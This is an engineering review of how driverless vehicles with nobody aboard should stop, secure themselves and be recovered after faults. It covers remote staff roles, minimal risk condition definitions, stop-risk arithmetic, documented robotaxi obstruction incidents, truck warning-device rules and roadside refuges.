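# Emergency stop, fallback and reset design for driverless vehicles with no human occupant

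## Driverless vehicles with nobody aboard and the people who can act on them

A driverless vehicle is one whose own hardware and software, called the automated driving system (ADS), do the whole driving task. Many driverless vehicles travel with nobody inside for part or all of the day. If an empty vehicle breaks down, hits something or receives an order to stop, no driver or passenger is there to respond. The response is left to the ADS, remote staff and people in the street, and there may be nobody to do some of the work.

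### Vehicles that travel empty

The most familiar case is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers but runs empty between one drop-off and the next pick-up. *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) models a fleet of 100 to 300 robotaxis to find its hazards, and treats driving without passengers as a separate operating phase. Waymo put its robotaxi fleet at over 3,000 vehicles when it answered questions from the US senator Edward Markey about its remote staff. Driverless freight trucks are another case. Aurora (2026), one of the seven companies that answered Markey's questions, supports its driverless trucks around the clock.

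Small delivery vehicles and mine haul trucks lie at opposite ends of the range. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021), a study from the British transport research company TRL, gives its lowest risk rating for support by remote staff to last-mile delivery, which it describes as travelling slowly on pavements and cycle lanes among pedestrians. It gives its highest rating, before any countermeasures, to heavy machinery driven remotely in mines and quarries, where the public stays out but workers on foot may be close to very large loads.

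Operators may not be certain whether a robotaxi is empty. Waymo lists occupancy checks among the simpler requests that its remote staff handle. Motional, another robotaxi developer, gives its remote agents exterior camera views but no video or audio from the cabin. A vehicle designed to behave differently when nobody is aboard therefore needs a reliable way to confirm that it is empty.

### What the ADS takes on, and what it leaves

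A developer designs an ADS for a particular set of roads, weather, speeds and times of day, called its operational design domain (ODD). For instance, the model fleet of Ma and colleagues may drive in light rain or fog but not on icy roads or through standing water. The fallback is what the vehicle does when it leaves the ODD or when the ADS can no longer drive normally. SAE International, the engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 3, the design still relies on a person who is ready to take over. At Level 4, the ADS does all the driving inside the ODD and also performs the fallback, which ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. A vehicle that runs empty, without a remote driver on call for every failure, therefore needs Level 4.

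The levels of driving automation define only how driving and fallback are divided between machine and person. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues that they therefore tell us very little about how people help run a fleet, since a service advertised as Level 4 may use remote advisers, response crews and, at times, human drivers.

### The jobs a driver did

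Suppose a driver feels a bump, or a passenger smells burning. One of them brings the car to a stop, gets out, looks underneath, sets out a warning triangle, calls for help, speaks to the police and at some point decides whether the car can go on. Most of this lies outside the driving task. With an empty vehicle, each job has possible substitutes:

| Job | ADS on board | People at a distance | People at the vehicle |
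|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a bump, noise or smell | Motion sensors, cameras, microphones | Remote assistance, after an alert | Bystander who telephones |
| Demand a stop | Fallback, if the ADS detects the problem | Remote staff, or a remote driver, with a stop command | Bystander or police, if the design gives them a means |
| Look under the vehicle | Sensors that cover the space, where fitted | Review of recorded images | Field crew, emergency services, bystander |
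| Set out warnings | Hazard lights | Little beyond the vehicle's own lights | Field crew or police |
| Call for help | Automatic alert to the operations centre | Operations centre | Bystander |
| Speak to police | Loudspeaker and microphone | Remote staff over that link | Field crew |
| Decide when to drive on | Self-checks | Remote staff with authority to approve | Field crew or technician |

Noticing is probably the hardest of these jobs to replace, because the others depend on it. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues compared the sensors on two research vehicles from 2007 and two later ones. All four have cameras, radar, lidar (laser ranging) and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. The later two also have microphones. None has a sensor for smell. An inertial unit can register a jolt, but nobody can tell from the jolt alone whether the vehicle hit a kerb or a person. The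 remote worker does not feel the jolt either. The same study lists the difficulty of reproducing physical sensation at a distance, and the risk that a remote operator will be unaware of a load working loose.

When nobody is aboard, the usual way to report a problem is an automatic alert. Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, and its ADS to pull over on detecting a collision whether or not staff confirm it. These measures only cover events that the ADS detects, and Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously for others. They wait in a pool for requests. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any one time, so even if only half the fleet was on the road, there would have been more than twenty cars to each agent. A passenger can report a burning smell that no sensor picks up, but when the car is empty, the report has to come from somebody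 outside who knows whom to call.

Physical work on the vehicle also has to be done on site. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues compare four roles, two aboard a test vehicle and two remote. The safety driver, who can take the wheel, and the test assistant, who watches the screens, ride in the vehicle, and only they may carry out repairs. All four can deal with the emergency services. Ma and colleagues make the operations centre responsible for calling first responders and sending recovery crews after an accident. Waymo has a specialised Event Response Team for collisions, contact with police and towing. If a problem cannot be solved remotely, Motional leaves its vehicle in the minimal risk condition and may send field staff. Somebody even has to go to the vehicle to shut a door that a departing passenger left ajar, and Koopman mentions gig workers who do this.

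The decision to drive on is different because software can easily make it, and sometimes does. In the model of Ma and colleagues, an unoccupied vehicle with a non-critical safety issue can drive itself to a safe place for collection. This saves a crew a trip and clears the road, but it depends on the software correctly judging the issue to be non-critical before anybody has looked at the vehicle.

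### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, staff at a distance respond to requests from the ADS or propose a path, while the ADS remains in control of the vehicle. Motional's *Smart Choices* describes the usual sequence. The car stops when it meets a situation it cannot resolve, such as a blocked lane that it could pass only by crossing a lane divider. The ADS generates several possible paths, and an agent confirms one or draws another on the screen. The ADS then checks the surroundings again, since a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb in the meantime, and moves only if the path is clear.

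In remote driving, by contrast, a person at a distance steers, accelerates and brakes directly. Delay on the link matters much more, because the driver is always responding to a scene that has already changed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a vehicle covers nearly nine metres at 65 mph and about 1.3 metres at 10 mph, so a low speed limit removes much of the hazard. Tesla allows its staff to take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and going no faster than 10 mph, to move a car out of a compromising position without waiting for somebody to reach it.

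The boundary between the two terms is not always clear. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. It is not remote driving in the ordinary sense, because the agent does not steer continuously. But the car still moves because a distant person judged that it should, and if something is under the car, the outcome depends on that judgement.

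Stopping a vehicle also does not fit neatly into either remote control or remote assistance. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance to exclude the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues likewise give the emergency stop button to remote control but not to remote assistance. Yet in the model fleet of Ma and colleagues, safety operators who never drive can command a car into a minimal risk condition, and Motional lets its agents direct a car to stop at an emergency scene. Under the British definition, these people go beyond assistance whenever they intervene against an immediate danger. A company that describes its staff only as assistants therefore does not make clear who, if anyone, may order a stop remotely.

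### Six roles in two places

Koopman responds to such difficulties by asking what a remote worker does instead of whether that person is a driver. His classification, published as part of a collaboration with the journalist Junko Yoshida, has six roles. A person can fill each role on site or over a data link, which makes twelve categories.

An operator handles at least one control loop, such as steering. A supervisor watches the automation and must step in when something goes wrong, even if the vehicle hasn't requested help. A decider answers specific questions from the system, such as whether a traffic light is red. A responder deals with incidents that the system's prepared questions don't cover, such as a car stuck in mud, a collision or a police officer at the window. Standby staff stay alert enough to take over one of the other roles in time. Maintainers inspect, repair and charge the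 vehicles, and may also judge remotely whether a car with a warning light should end its trip.

For an empty vehicle, the important distinction is between supervisors and deciders. Koopman defines a supervisor as someone who must notice problems, and a decider as someone who only responds when the system detects a problem and requests a decision. Waymo's ordinary agents are deciders by this definition. A fleet staffed only with deciders has nobody responsible for spotting what the ADS missed.

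The responder matters more once the vehicle has stopped. Koopman points out that a crash may have damaged the sensors and actuators the vehicle needs to make its next move safely. If the vehicle cannot sense the space beneath it, staff may also need to review the preceding events to find out whether someone is under it, as happened in the 2023 Cruise crash. He would judge responders on the timing of their actions as well as the quality of their decisions.

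Official vocabularies divide the work differently from Koopman. SAE's remote assistant, as summarised in *Automated Driving Roles*, may talk to first responders, which Koopman would count as incident response. According to DGITM (2024), the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, French law separates an operator, who carries out remote interventions, from a supervisor, who checks that the operator follows the procedures. Koopman's supervisor oversees a vehicle, so a contract or safety case that uses the word without defining it could leave the vehicle unwatched.

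Companies resist part of this scheme. Aurora cites an industry best practice under which remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions, because the ADS alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. Koopman replies that a person whose answer changes what the vehicle does has contributed to safety or to danger, and that if the answer changes nothing, there was no reason to ask. An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 supports him. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the remote assistant was asked, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites US crash investigators, who found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from the assistant and passed the bus while its stop sign was extended. An ADS can reject a path that runs into an obstacle its sensors detect, but it has much less information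 to use when it is unsure what a signal means.

The dispute has a legal side. Yoshida, in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, relays Koopman's worry that if remote staff officially have no safety role, an injured person cannot easily sue for their negligence and must prove a product defect, which takes longer and costs more. If the vehicle was empty, no occupant can testify to what it did.

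### From driving to driving again

A small set of states is enough to describe what can happen to an empty vehicle between an event and its next journey.

- Driving: the ADS performs the driving task inside its ODD, with or without remote assistance. A failure, a collision, an ODD limit or a demand to stop ends this state.
- Manoeuvring to a stop: the vehicle brakes in its lane or heads for a safer place. It leaves this state when it comes to rest.
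- Stopped: the vehicle stands still but has power and could move again. After a remote stop it is in this state.
- Inhibited: the vehicle stands still and a condition in its software or hardware forbids it to move. If the inhibit is latched, it persists after its cause has gone, until someone deliberately clears it. That act is a reset, and it returns the vehicle to stopped.
- Off: a person has used a physical control, after which no software or remote command can move the vehicle. Only a physical act ends this state, and the vehicle then becomes inhibited or stopped.
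- Released: somebody, or software with the authority to do so, has decided that the stopped vehicle may drive. Driving resumes when the ADS finds a clear path.

A vehicle cannot go directly from inhibited or off to driving. After a routine question about a blocked lane, it may take only seconds to go from stopped through released to driving, with an agent's approval and a last check by the ADS. After a collision, a crew may first have to kneel beside the vehicle to inspect it. Tesla lets its remote staff reboot a car's systems. In these terms a reboot is at most a reset, because the car would be stopped and somebody would still have to decide whether it may go.

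## What counts as a minimal risk condition when the vehicle is empty

An ADS that ends a trip early has to leave the vehicle in a minimal risk condition (MRC). The term clearly applies to a car stopped on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights flashing, but it is harder to apply to an empty car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway or across the exit of a fire station.

### The definitions

SAE's J3016, the standard for levels of automation, defines the MRC as a "stable, stopped condition". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definition, under which a user or an ADS may bring the vehicle to this condition after the fallback to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) gives a similar definition with a wider purpose,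 which is to reduce the risk of "a collision or other loss".

BSI adds three notes to the definition. The first gives examples of why a trip might end, such as mechanical breakdown, ADS failure, departure from the ODD, or a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over. According to the second, the form of the MRC depends heavily on the ODD and the reason for stopping. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. The third extends the definition to remotely operated vehicles.

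The British definition has become less demanding in one respect since BSI first published it in January 2020. That version described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", and did not require the vehicle to be stationary. From June 2020 the vehicle had to be stopped, but the stop only had to reduce the risk. BSI added "other loss" to the definition in March 2022. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, likewise describes the current consensus as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Almost any stop meets that definition if the alternative is to keep driving without working sensors.

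If an empty vehicle stops without a crash but blocks an ambulance, the delay can count against the stop under BSI's definition, which includes "other loss", but not under the SAE wording. However, BSI's definition does not list the losses it covers.

Neither definition includes acceptance criteria. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, noted that J3016 gives none for a particular MRC in a particular situation. Whether a stop counts as an MRC also depends on how the vehicle came to rest. If a working ADS stops a car with a broken axle in its lane, the result is an MRC. If the ADS has lost its computers and a simpler backup brakes the car in the same lane, the stop is failure mitigation under J3016. A stop made because a passenger pressed a stop button is neither. BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025),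 a guide to choosing where and how to stop, excludes manoeuvres commanded by an outside agent such as an enforcement agency. A lorry driver coming up from behind faces the same obstacle in all four cases, so a specification for the stopped state should cover them all.

### Whether a stop in a live lane qualifies

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes two senses of "minimal risk condition" (MRC) in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The attainable MRC is the state the vehicle can reach given every constraint on it, including faults and limits in the automated driving system (ADS). The expected MRC is the state it should reach given its surroundings and the condition of the rest of the vehicle, without allowing for faults or limits in the ADS.

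In two of Smith's three examples, a lane stop qualifies in both senses. Reaching the shoulder may be physically impossible if the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or if a blizzard or crash makes a narrow road impassable. In the third example, the car hits a deer and loses critical sensors, so the ADS can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. But the rest of the car still works, so the expected MRC is on the shoulder and the ADS has failed to reach it.

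Smith does not think every such failure deserves blame, but he worries that the definitions become circular without the second sense. If an MRC is whatever state a given ADS can manage, then any ADS that reliably stops always reaches one, and a system that can only brake in its own lane counts as Level 4. He therefore proposes a minimum requirement that the ADS stop the vehicle outside the active travel lanes unless the surroundings or the rest of the vehicle prevent it. Fitting too small a backup battery does not exempt a developer from this requirement.

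The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium accepts more in-lane stops. It prefers that the vehicle park out of traffic, but it allows a lane stop when a car's redundant sensors contradict each other, or when a car loses main power in stop-and-go traffic and would drain its reserve before reaching the roadside. The first case is an ADS failure by Smith's test. The second may be one too, since a larger reserve might have got the car to the roadside. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), an international standard, also counts in-lane stops among the manoeuvres for reaching an MRC.

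Smith admits that his test has a practical weakness. Somebody has to decide whether a part such as a brake actuator belongs to the ADS or to the vehicle. In a vehicle designed from the start to have no driver, the two are so closely integrated that the answer may be arbitrary.

Koopman raises a different objection, that "minimal" does not specify a level of risk. An MRC is only the best option available at the time, and it may still be bad. Brettin and colleagues make the point more formally by reserving "safe state" for a state without unreasonable risk, which excludes an MRC above the accepted level of risk. In Smith's example of the broken driveshaft, a driver who runs into the car may die even though the car is exactly where it should be.

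In *Automated vehicles*, a study of what happens after private cars reach an MRC, Kröger and Brettin (2026) use an accepted risk threshold throughout but decline to define it. They also describe cases where no option meets the threshold, so a remote operator must choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at unacceptable risk. One remedy they propose is to exclude from the ODD any stretch of road with no acceptable place to stop, even if the ADS is capable of driving there. Applied strictly, this would probably bar driverless vehicles from many bridges and tunnels without shoulders.

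Smith's test is most useful after the event, for judging whether the ADS did its job. Koopman's objection is relevant to choosing roads beforehand, and also to the minutes after the stop, when a vehicle that has stopped correctly may still need to be moved urgently.

### Frequency, position and time

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* that an ADS needs a hierarchy of MRCs to cope with different degradations. As Kröger and Brettin summarise their criterion, an MRC may be acceptable depending on the combination of how often the vehicle makes such stops, how risky the position is, and how fast somebody resolves the situation.

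The simplest estimate of the risk from standing still is f × r × t per thousand hours of driving, where f is the number of fallback stops in that time, r is the risk per minute in the stopped position, and t is the number of minutes until the vehicle is gone. Suppose, for illustration, that each minute stopped carries 1 unit of risk on the shoulder and 20 units in a lane. A car on the shoulder for 120 minutes then carries 120 units of risk, the same as a car in the lane for 6 minutes. An operator who leaves a car on the shoulder for two hours can therefore lose the whole benefit of having reached the shoulder.

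A lane stop is still worse than a shoulder stop when the response time is the same. If the same crew needs 60 minutes to reach the car in either place, the lane stop carries 1,200 units and the shoulder stop 60. The two are equal only when somebody clears the lane twenty times faster than the shoulder.

Driving to the stopping place also carries risk. BSI combines the manoeuvre, the stopped condition and the event that triggered them into one "minimal risk event", and recommends choosing the combination with the lowest overall risk. If m is the risk of the manoeuvre, r the risk per minute while stopped and t the number of minutes stopped, the total risk of a stop is m + r × t. A car that must cross two busy lanes with a damaged sensor to reach the shoulder might add 100 units of risk. Crossing is still worthwhile if the car would otherwise spend an hour stopped in the lane, but not if staff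 can get it moving again after two minutes.

The formula treats r as constant, although darkness, fog or a change in traffic can alter it while the vehicle waits. It also assumes that stops do not affect each other. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (2021), a field study of roadside support, warns that disruption and safety risks increase when several vehicles hand over control or stop at similar times in the same area. A recovery crew can also attend to only one vehicle at a time, so t grows for the others. If r counts only crashes, the formula leaves out other harms, such as the delay to an ambulance stuck behind the vehicle.

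### Stops that obstruct the street

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, June 2026) examines the obstruction of streets. It collects eleven publicly documented incidents from news reports, city filings and a California legislative hearing, and sorts them by whether perception, planning or control fell short. It then reviews technology that might have helped.

The cases Tandon and colleagues describe include about ten robotaxis that stopped together in travel lanes in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and could not clear the narrow streets. In Austin, several cars pulled over during severe weather, as intended, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, also in Austin, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders moved the robotaxi by hand. They conclude that stopping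 reduces the immediate risk of collision but does not guarantee a safe outcome. In their view, the vehicles lack the ability to recognise people with authority over the road and follow their instructions.

The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. One obstructed ambulance is enough to show that a stop can do harm. The study cannot establish how often this happens from its eleven incidents, which it describes as a small sample from an inconsistent reporting system. Five come from the same hearing, one involves a food delivery robot, and about four are not obstructions, such as a car that drove away from police. The study also sorted the incidents by cause using public accounts rather than vehicle data. The gesture recogniser that the review cites as a remedy was almost 97% accurate and took about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions and with a limited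 set of standard gestures. Recognising a police officer would not have helped in North Beach, where the cars could not move.

### What an empty vehicle needs once it has stopped

An empty car has no occupants to injure in a rear-end collision or to evacuate, so it can stop in places that would be unsuitable for a car with passengers, such as a gap beside a barrier where the doors cannot open, or rough ground that damages the suspension. The lack of occupants does not reduce the risk to people in other vehicles, cyclists who have to swerve around the car, or the crew who collect it.

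The absence of an occupant also affects two of the three factors. The vehicle's position is riskier if nobody puts warnings on the road, and the stop lasts longer if nobody calls for help. A specification for the stopped state has to provide for the work an occupant would have done, and eight items cover most of it.

- Position: outside every travel lane unless the road or a fault outside the ADS prevents it, as Smith proposes. The incidents above suggest further exclusions, such as ramps, fire station exits and routes that emergency vehicles are using. Railway tracks also belong on the list.
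- Brake hold: a mechanism that keeps the vehicle stationary without electrical power, which the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium also recommends. Recovery crews need a documented way to release it, or a car with a flat battery becomes an obstacle that nobody can push.
- Lights: hazard lights from the start of the manoeuvre, and side lights after dark, for as long as the vehicle stands there.
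- Warning devices: something that alerts approaching drivers earlier than the hazard lights do, especially on fast roads and beyond bends.
- Doors: shut, so that none hangs open into a cycle lane, and locked against theft. Emergency services must still be able to open them with the main battery dead, because they may need to check that the car really is empty.
- Contact with a person: an automatic message with the location, the reason for the stop and the state of the vehicle, which a named member of staff has to accept. People in the street need a voice link and a telephone number on the bodywork. BSI added a method for communicating incidents to the second version of its guide.
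- Power reserve: enough energy for the lights, the link, the locks and some cameras until the latest time at which a crew might arrive, and enough for a short move if the vehicle can still drive.
- Time limit: a clock that starts when the wheels stop and escalates the case if nobody has resolved it. With a ceiling of 120 units per stop, the earlier figures would allow 6 minutes in a lane and 120 on a shoulder.

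The time limit is probably the item developers are most likely to leave out, because the usual definitions treat the stop as the end of the event. Kröger and Brettin mapped the possible outcomes of five causes of a stop as trees, in two sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants. They concluded that even a stop on the shoulder may not stay safe as traffic changes, and that somebody should end it as quickly as possible. Their conclusion rests on expert judgement rather than measurement, but it agrees with the arithmetic. A time limit also requires a person or crew who can respond within it. An alarm after six minutes achieves little if the nearest crew is forty minutes away, so an operator that cannot meet the limit on a given road should not send empty vehicles there.

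### Warning triangles and driverless trucks

US law already specifies part of the stopped state for heavy vehicles, but the rule is written for vehicles with a driver. Under the federal motor carrier regulations, the driver of a commercial truck that stops on the road or its shoulder, other than for ordinary traffic, must switch on the hazard lights immediately and put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within 10 minutes. On an ordinary two-way road, one goes about 3 metres from the truck in the direction of approaching traffic, and the other two go about 30 metres away, one in each direction. On a divided highway, all three go in the direction of approaching traffic, the furthest at about 60 metres. The rule does not apply to an ordinary robotaxi, which is too small to count as a commercial motor vehicle.

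A driverless truck can switch on its lights when it stops on the shoulder, but nobody is aboard to place warning triangles behind it. In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to accept flashing beacons on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024, saying the companies had not shown an equivalent level of safety. Aurora challenged the refusal in court, and in October 2025 the agency granted it a renewable three-month waiver to use the beacons. The waiver did not change the rule on warning devices, so an operator has to check that a waiver or exemption is in force before sending out a truck with nobody aboard.

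There are reasonable arguments for both beacons and warning triangles. A truck at 65 mph covers the 60 metres from the furthest triangle to the stopped truck in about two seconds, so a driver who notices the triangle only on reaching it has very little time to react. A high, bright beacon may be visible from much further away. It also starts at once, whereas triangles can take up to 10 minutes to put out, and nobody has to walk beside fast traffic to place it. But a beacon marks only the truck itself. If the truck has stopped beyond a crest or a bend, approaching drivers may see a triangle placed further back before they see the truck. Unlike a reflective triangle, a beacon also stops working when its power runs out.

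### Hard cases

Stopping in a motorway lane is the clearest test of the time limit. Kröger and Brettin rate a stop there as much more dangerous than one in an urban lane because of the difference in speed, and want a remote operator to try to move the car to the shoulder or back into traffic. They warn that the link might drop partway through the move, a damaged car might swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who expect the car to stay still might not react when it moves. The choice is a little simpler when the car is empty, since waiting puts no passenger at risk. Waiting still endangers the drivers behind, so the stop fails the specification on position and is tolerable only while somebody is actively working to end it.

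When a vehicle is stopped on a level crossing, the risk may be almost nothing until a train comes, and then a collision may be close to certain. No stop on the tracks should count as an MRC in Koopman's sense, whatever the ADS did to avoid it, although one caused by a sudden mechanical failure could count in Smith's. Protection has to come from a rule that the vehicle does not enter the crossing until there is room for it on the far side. If the vehicle fails there anyway, staff at its operations centre need to call the railway first. Because an empty vehicle has no driver to read the emergency number posted at the crossing, the operator should store the number with the map.

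The contact requirement is harder to meet in tunnels, where the mobile signal may be poor and smoke may block the cameras' view. A car stopped across the only lane can also trap everyone behind it. If the fault still allows the ADS to drive slowly, it should usually continue to the exit. Not entering the tunnel would be better still. CEDR, the association of European road authorities, describes tunnels in detail in its work on advance information, along with bad weather, road works and traffic jams. If the road authority warns the ADS about a problem ahead, the ADS can act before it needs a fallback.

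A stationary vehicle is not always in a stable condition, for example when water is rising around it. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium lists a flooded road as a reason to stop in the lane, which is sensible when the water lies ahead. Staying there is not sensible if the water is rising, because the car may lose power or float into something else. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues (2026), in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, say that an ADS should keep reassessing its position in severe weather and move if conditions worsen. An empty car has no driver to notice water coming in, so some sensors have to stay on after the stop. Moving again also conflicts with any lock that forbids movement after a fault, so the rules for leaving the stopped state have to provide for it.

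A car parked at a fire scene may have almost no crash risk, but the stop is still unacceptable because hoses and engines need the space. The car should pull over before it reaches the scene. If it has already stopped there, the useful measure is how long it takes to get out of the way after a firefighter asks, which depends on how fast a remote agent answers and whether the crew can move the car themselves. The empty vehicle may also catch fire itself. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that two Waymo cars caught fire after driving over fireworks in San Francisco on the weekend of 4 July 2026, and that one had nobody inside. A burning car with no passengers should stop quickly, but preferably not beside a building or a queue of occupied cars.

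The clearest failure of the power reserve happened the same weekend. After the fireworks displays, Waymo cars joined a very heavy traffic jam, and some apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road, a number of them at intersections full of pedestrians. Trock, who draws on news reports and social media posts, describes drivers who got out to shout at the cars and found nobody at the wheel. Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach the stranded cars and clear them.

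A car waiting in a traffic jam has not failed, so it has no reason to begin a fallback. But if its battery runs out there, it will block the road and be unable to move out of the way. For example, a car that draws 3 kW while queuing with its computers, sensors and cooling running would last three hours on 9 kWh. Parked with only its lights, radio link and a few cameras on, it might draw 0.3 kW and last thirty hours. These figures are illustrative, but they are a reason to make a minimum charge one of the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), so that the car leaves the queue while it can still reach a kerb. An empty car can leave sooner than an occupied one because it has no passenger to take home. The operator could also keep the car away from events likely to cause long jams, such as fireworks displays.

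The gridlock also shows a weakness in the time limit. The cars blocked the roads that recovery crews needed, so each additional breakdown probably made the other cars wait longer. An operator that plans for one breakdown at a time will underestimate the energy reserve and the number of crews it needs.

### Refuges beside the road

Some of these cases would be easier if the vehicle had a safer place to stop. García and colleagues describe a ranking of stopping places, based on BSI's work, from lowest to highest risk: designated parking areas, lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, bus or cycle lanes, and a lane stop that blocks traffic completely. Local geometry, weather, traffic, passenger load and cargo modify the ranking. An empty vehicle scores better on passenger load, but this doesn't reduce the risk to cyclists if it stops in their lane.

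Two kinds of refuge have been proposed for highways. An emergency refuge lane is a long lay-by beyond the hard shoulder, with room for several vehicles. A vehicle can reach it directly from the shoulder, but vehicles stopped there remain exposed to passing traffic, and the lane can fill up. A safe harbour is a parking area away from the main carriageway, for example in the unused land between the ramps of an interchange. It holds more vehicles and protects them better, but a vehicle with a serious fault may not reach it.

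To work out the dimensions of a refuge lane, the team had three human drivers pull in behind a parked car at 10, 20 and 30 km/h, ten times at each speed. The lane was 2.7 metres wide, and the cars approached along a 2.5-metre strip representing the shoulder. The team measured the gap left in front, the distance from the edge, the time taken and the deceleration. The results help estimate how many cars fit in the lane, but a driver with good eyesight would probably park better than an ADS that has just lost a sensor.

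A refuge also needs a free space when the vehicle arrives. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* describes the first field tests of a system in which roadside equipment sends connected vehicles locations where they could stop safely and spreads their handovers of control along the road. This information could help an empty vehicle, since nobody aboard can look ahead for a space, but the vehicle still needs a fallback that works when the message does not arrive.

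Parking spaces are normally wide enough for people to open the doors and get out, which an empty vehicle does not need. Narrower bays would let a safe harbour hold more empty vehicles, but only if the recovery crew can still get a tow bar to the car. Highway refuges would not have helped in San Francisco in July, where the cars stood in city streets. The equivalent there would be kerb space that the city and the operators agree on before a large event, close enough for a car to reach on its remaining charge.

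## How an empty vehicle brings itself to a stop after a failure

A minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the driving that takes a vehicle from normal operation to a stop after a failure. It can end at a refuge or an agreed length of kerb only if the vehicle can still get there. With nobody aboard, the vehicle has to detect the problem, assess what still works, choose a manoeuvre, carry it out and secure itself at standstill.

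### From detection to standstill

ISO's 2024 standard on the minimal risk manoeuvre lists much the same triggers as BSI gives for ending a trip. It does not cover how an automated driving system should detect them, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible cases. Two vehicles that both meet the standard could therefore start the manoeuvre at different times after the same fault.

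Some faults are easy to detect. A watchdog device registers a failure when a computer's regular signal stops, and the ADS can detect a weak brake by comparing commanded with measured deceleration. Crossing an ODD limit can be harder to detect, since rain may gradually exceed the intensity the designers allowed for. Brettin and colleagues describe an ADS that crosses such a limit undetected and keeps driving normally. The danger appears only when something else fails, because nobody has established that the vehicle can stop safely in those conditions. An empty vehicle has no passenger who might report the worsening weather before then.

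The next step is to work out what the vehicle can still do. Ackermann (2023), in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, distinguishes four cases. A fail-operational system still does its full job despite the fault, and a fail-degraded system does it less well. A fail-safe system stops doing its job but reaches a defined condition and stays safe, while a fail-unsafe system cannot reach a safe condition. The category depends on the combination of faults, so the same car might be fail-safe after losing one lidar but fail-unsafe after losing that lidar and half its braking on a wet hill.

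The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium notes that a degraded vehicle can sometimes finish its trip at a lower speed or on easier roads. Finishing the trip has some value to a passenger, but when the vehicle is empty it mostly saves the operator a recovery journey. An empty vehicle can therefore reasonably stop for smaller faults than an occupied one, provided it has a good place to stop.

If the vehicle cannot continue, the ADS has to choose an MRM. ISO divides these into road-shoulder stops and traffic-lane stops. To leave the lane and park, a vehicle needs steering, braking, propulsion and the ability to detect and respond to other road users. A stop in the lane requires less. ISO sets control requirements and tests for the two simplest kinds, a straight stop (type 1) and an in-lane stop (type 2), in which the vehicle also steers to stay within its lane. A car braking moderately from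 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop. If it makes a straight stop on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, it ends up nearly 3 metres to one side, with most of the car in the next lane or off the road.

ISO's framework provides for changing the type of stop during the manoeuvre, and ISO expects the ADS to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk. In 2019 the Consortium asked standards developers for criteria on when a vehicle should abandon an attempt to park and stop in its path instead. For example, a car may be crossing towards the shoulder when the sensor on that side fails. If it carries on, it may hit a motorcyclist it cannot detect, and if it stops at once, it blocks two lanes. A designer can avoid some of these situations by having the car check, before it crosses each lane line, that it could still stop acceptably if the next part of the move failed. The ADS needs good evidence that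 a missing capability has returned before it changes to a more ambitious stop, which requires more of the vehicle than a simpler one.

The vehicle should stop in the safest way it can, which under ISO's standard is not necessarily the quickest. It may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a lane. A separate collision-avoidance function runs at the same time, so the car can still brake hard for a pedestrian. A 2022 draft of EU rules, which Ackermann quotes, sets a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², with more allowed after a severe failure. At 4 m/s², a car takes about 3.5 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, and about 8 seconds and 140 metres from 120 km/h. The Consortium wants every vehicle to keep enough power for a controlled stop from its highest speed at all times, including while it is trying to reach the roadside.

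Once a minimal risk maneuver has begun, the automated driving system cannot return to normal driving automatically, even if the fault clears during the maneuver. A brief pause within the operational design domain, such as a wait for conditions to change, is not a minimal risk maneuver, so the system may drive on afterwards.

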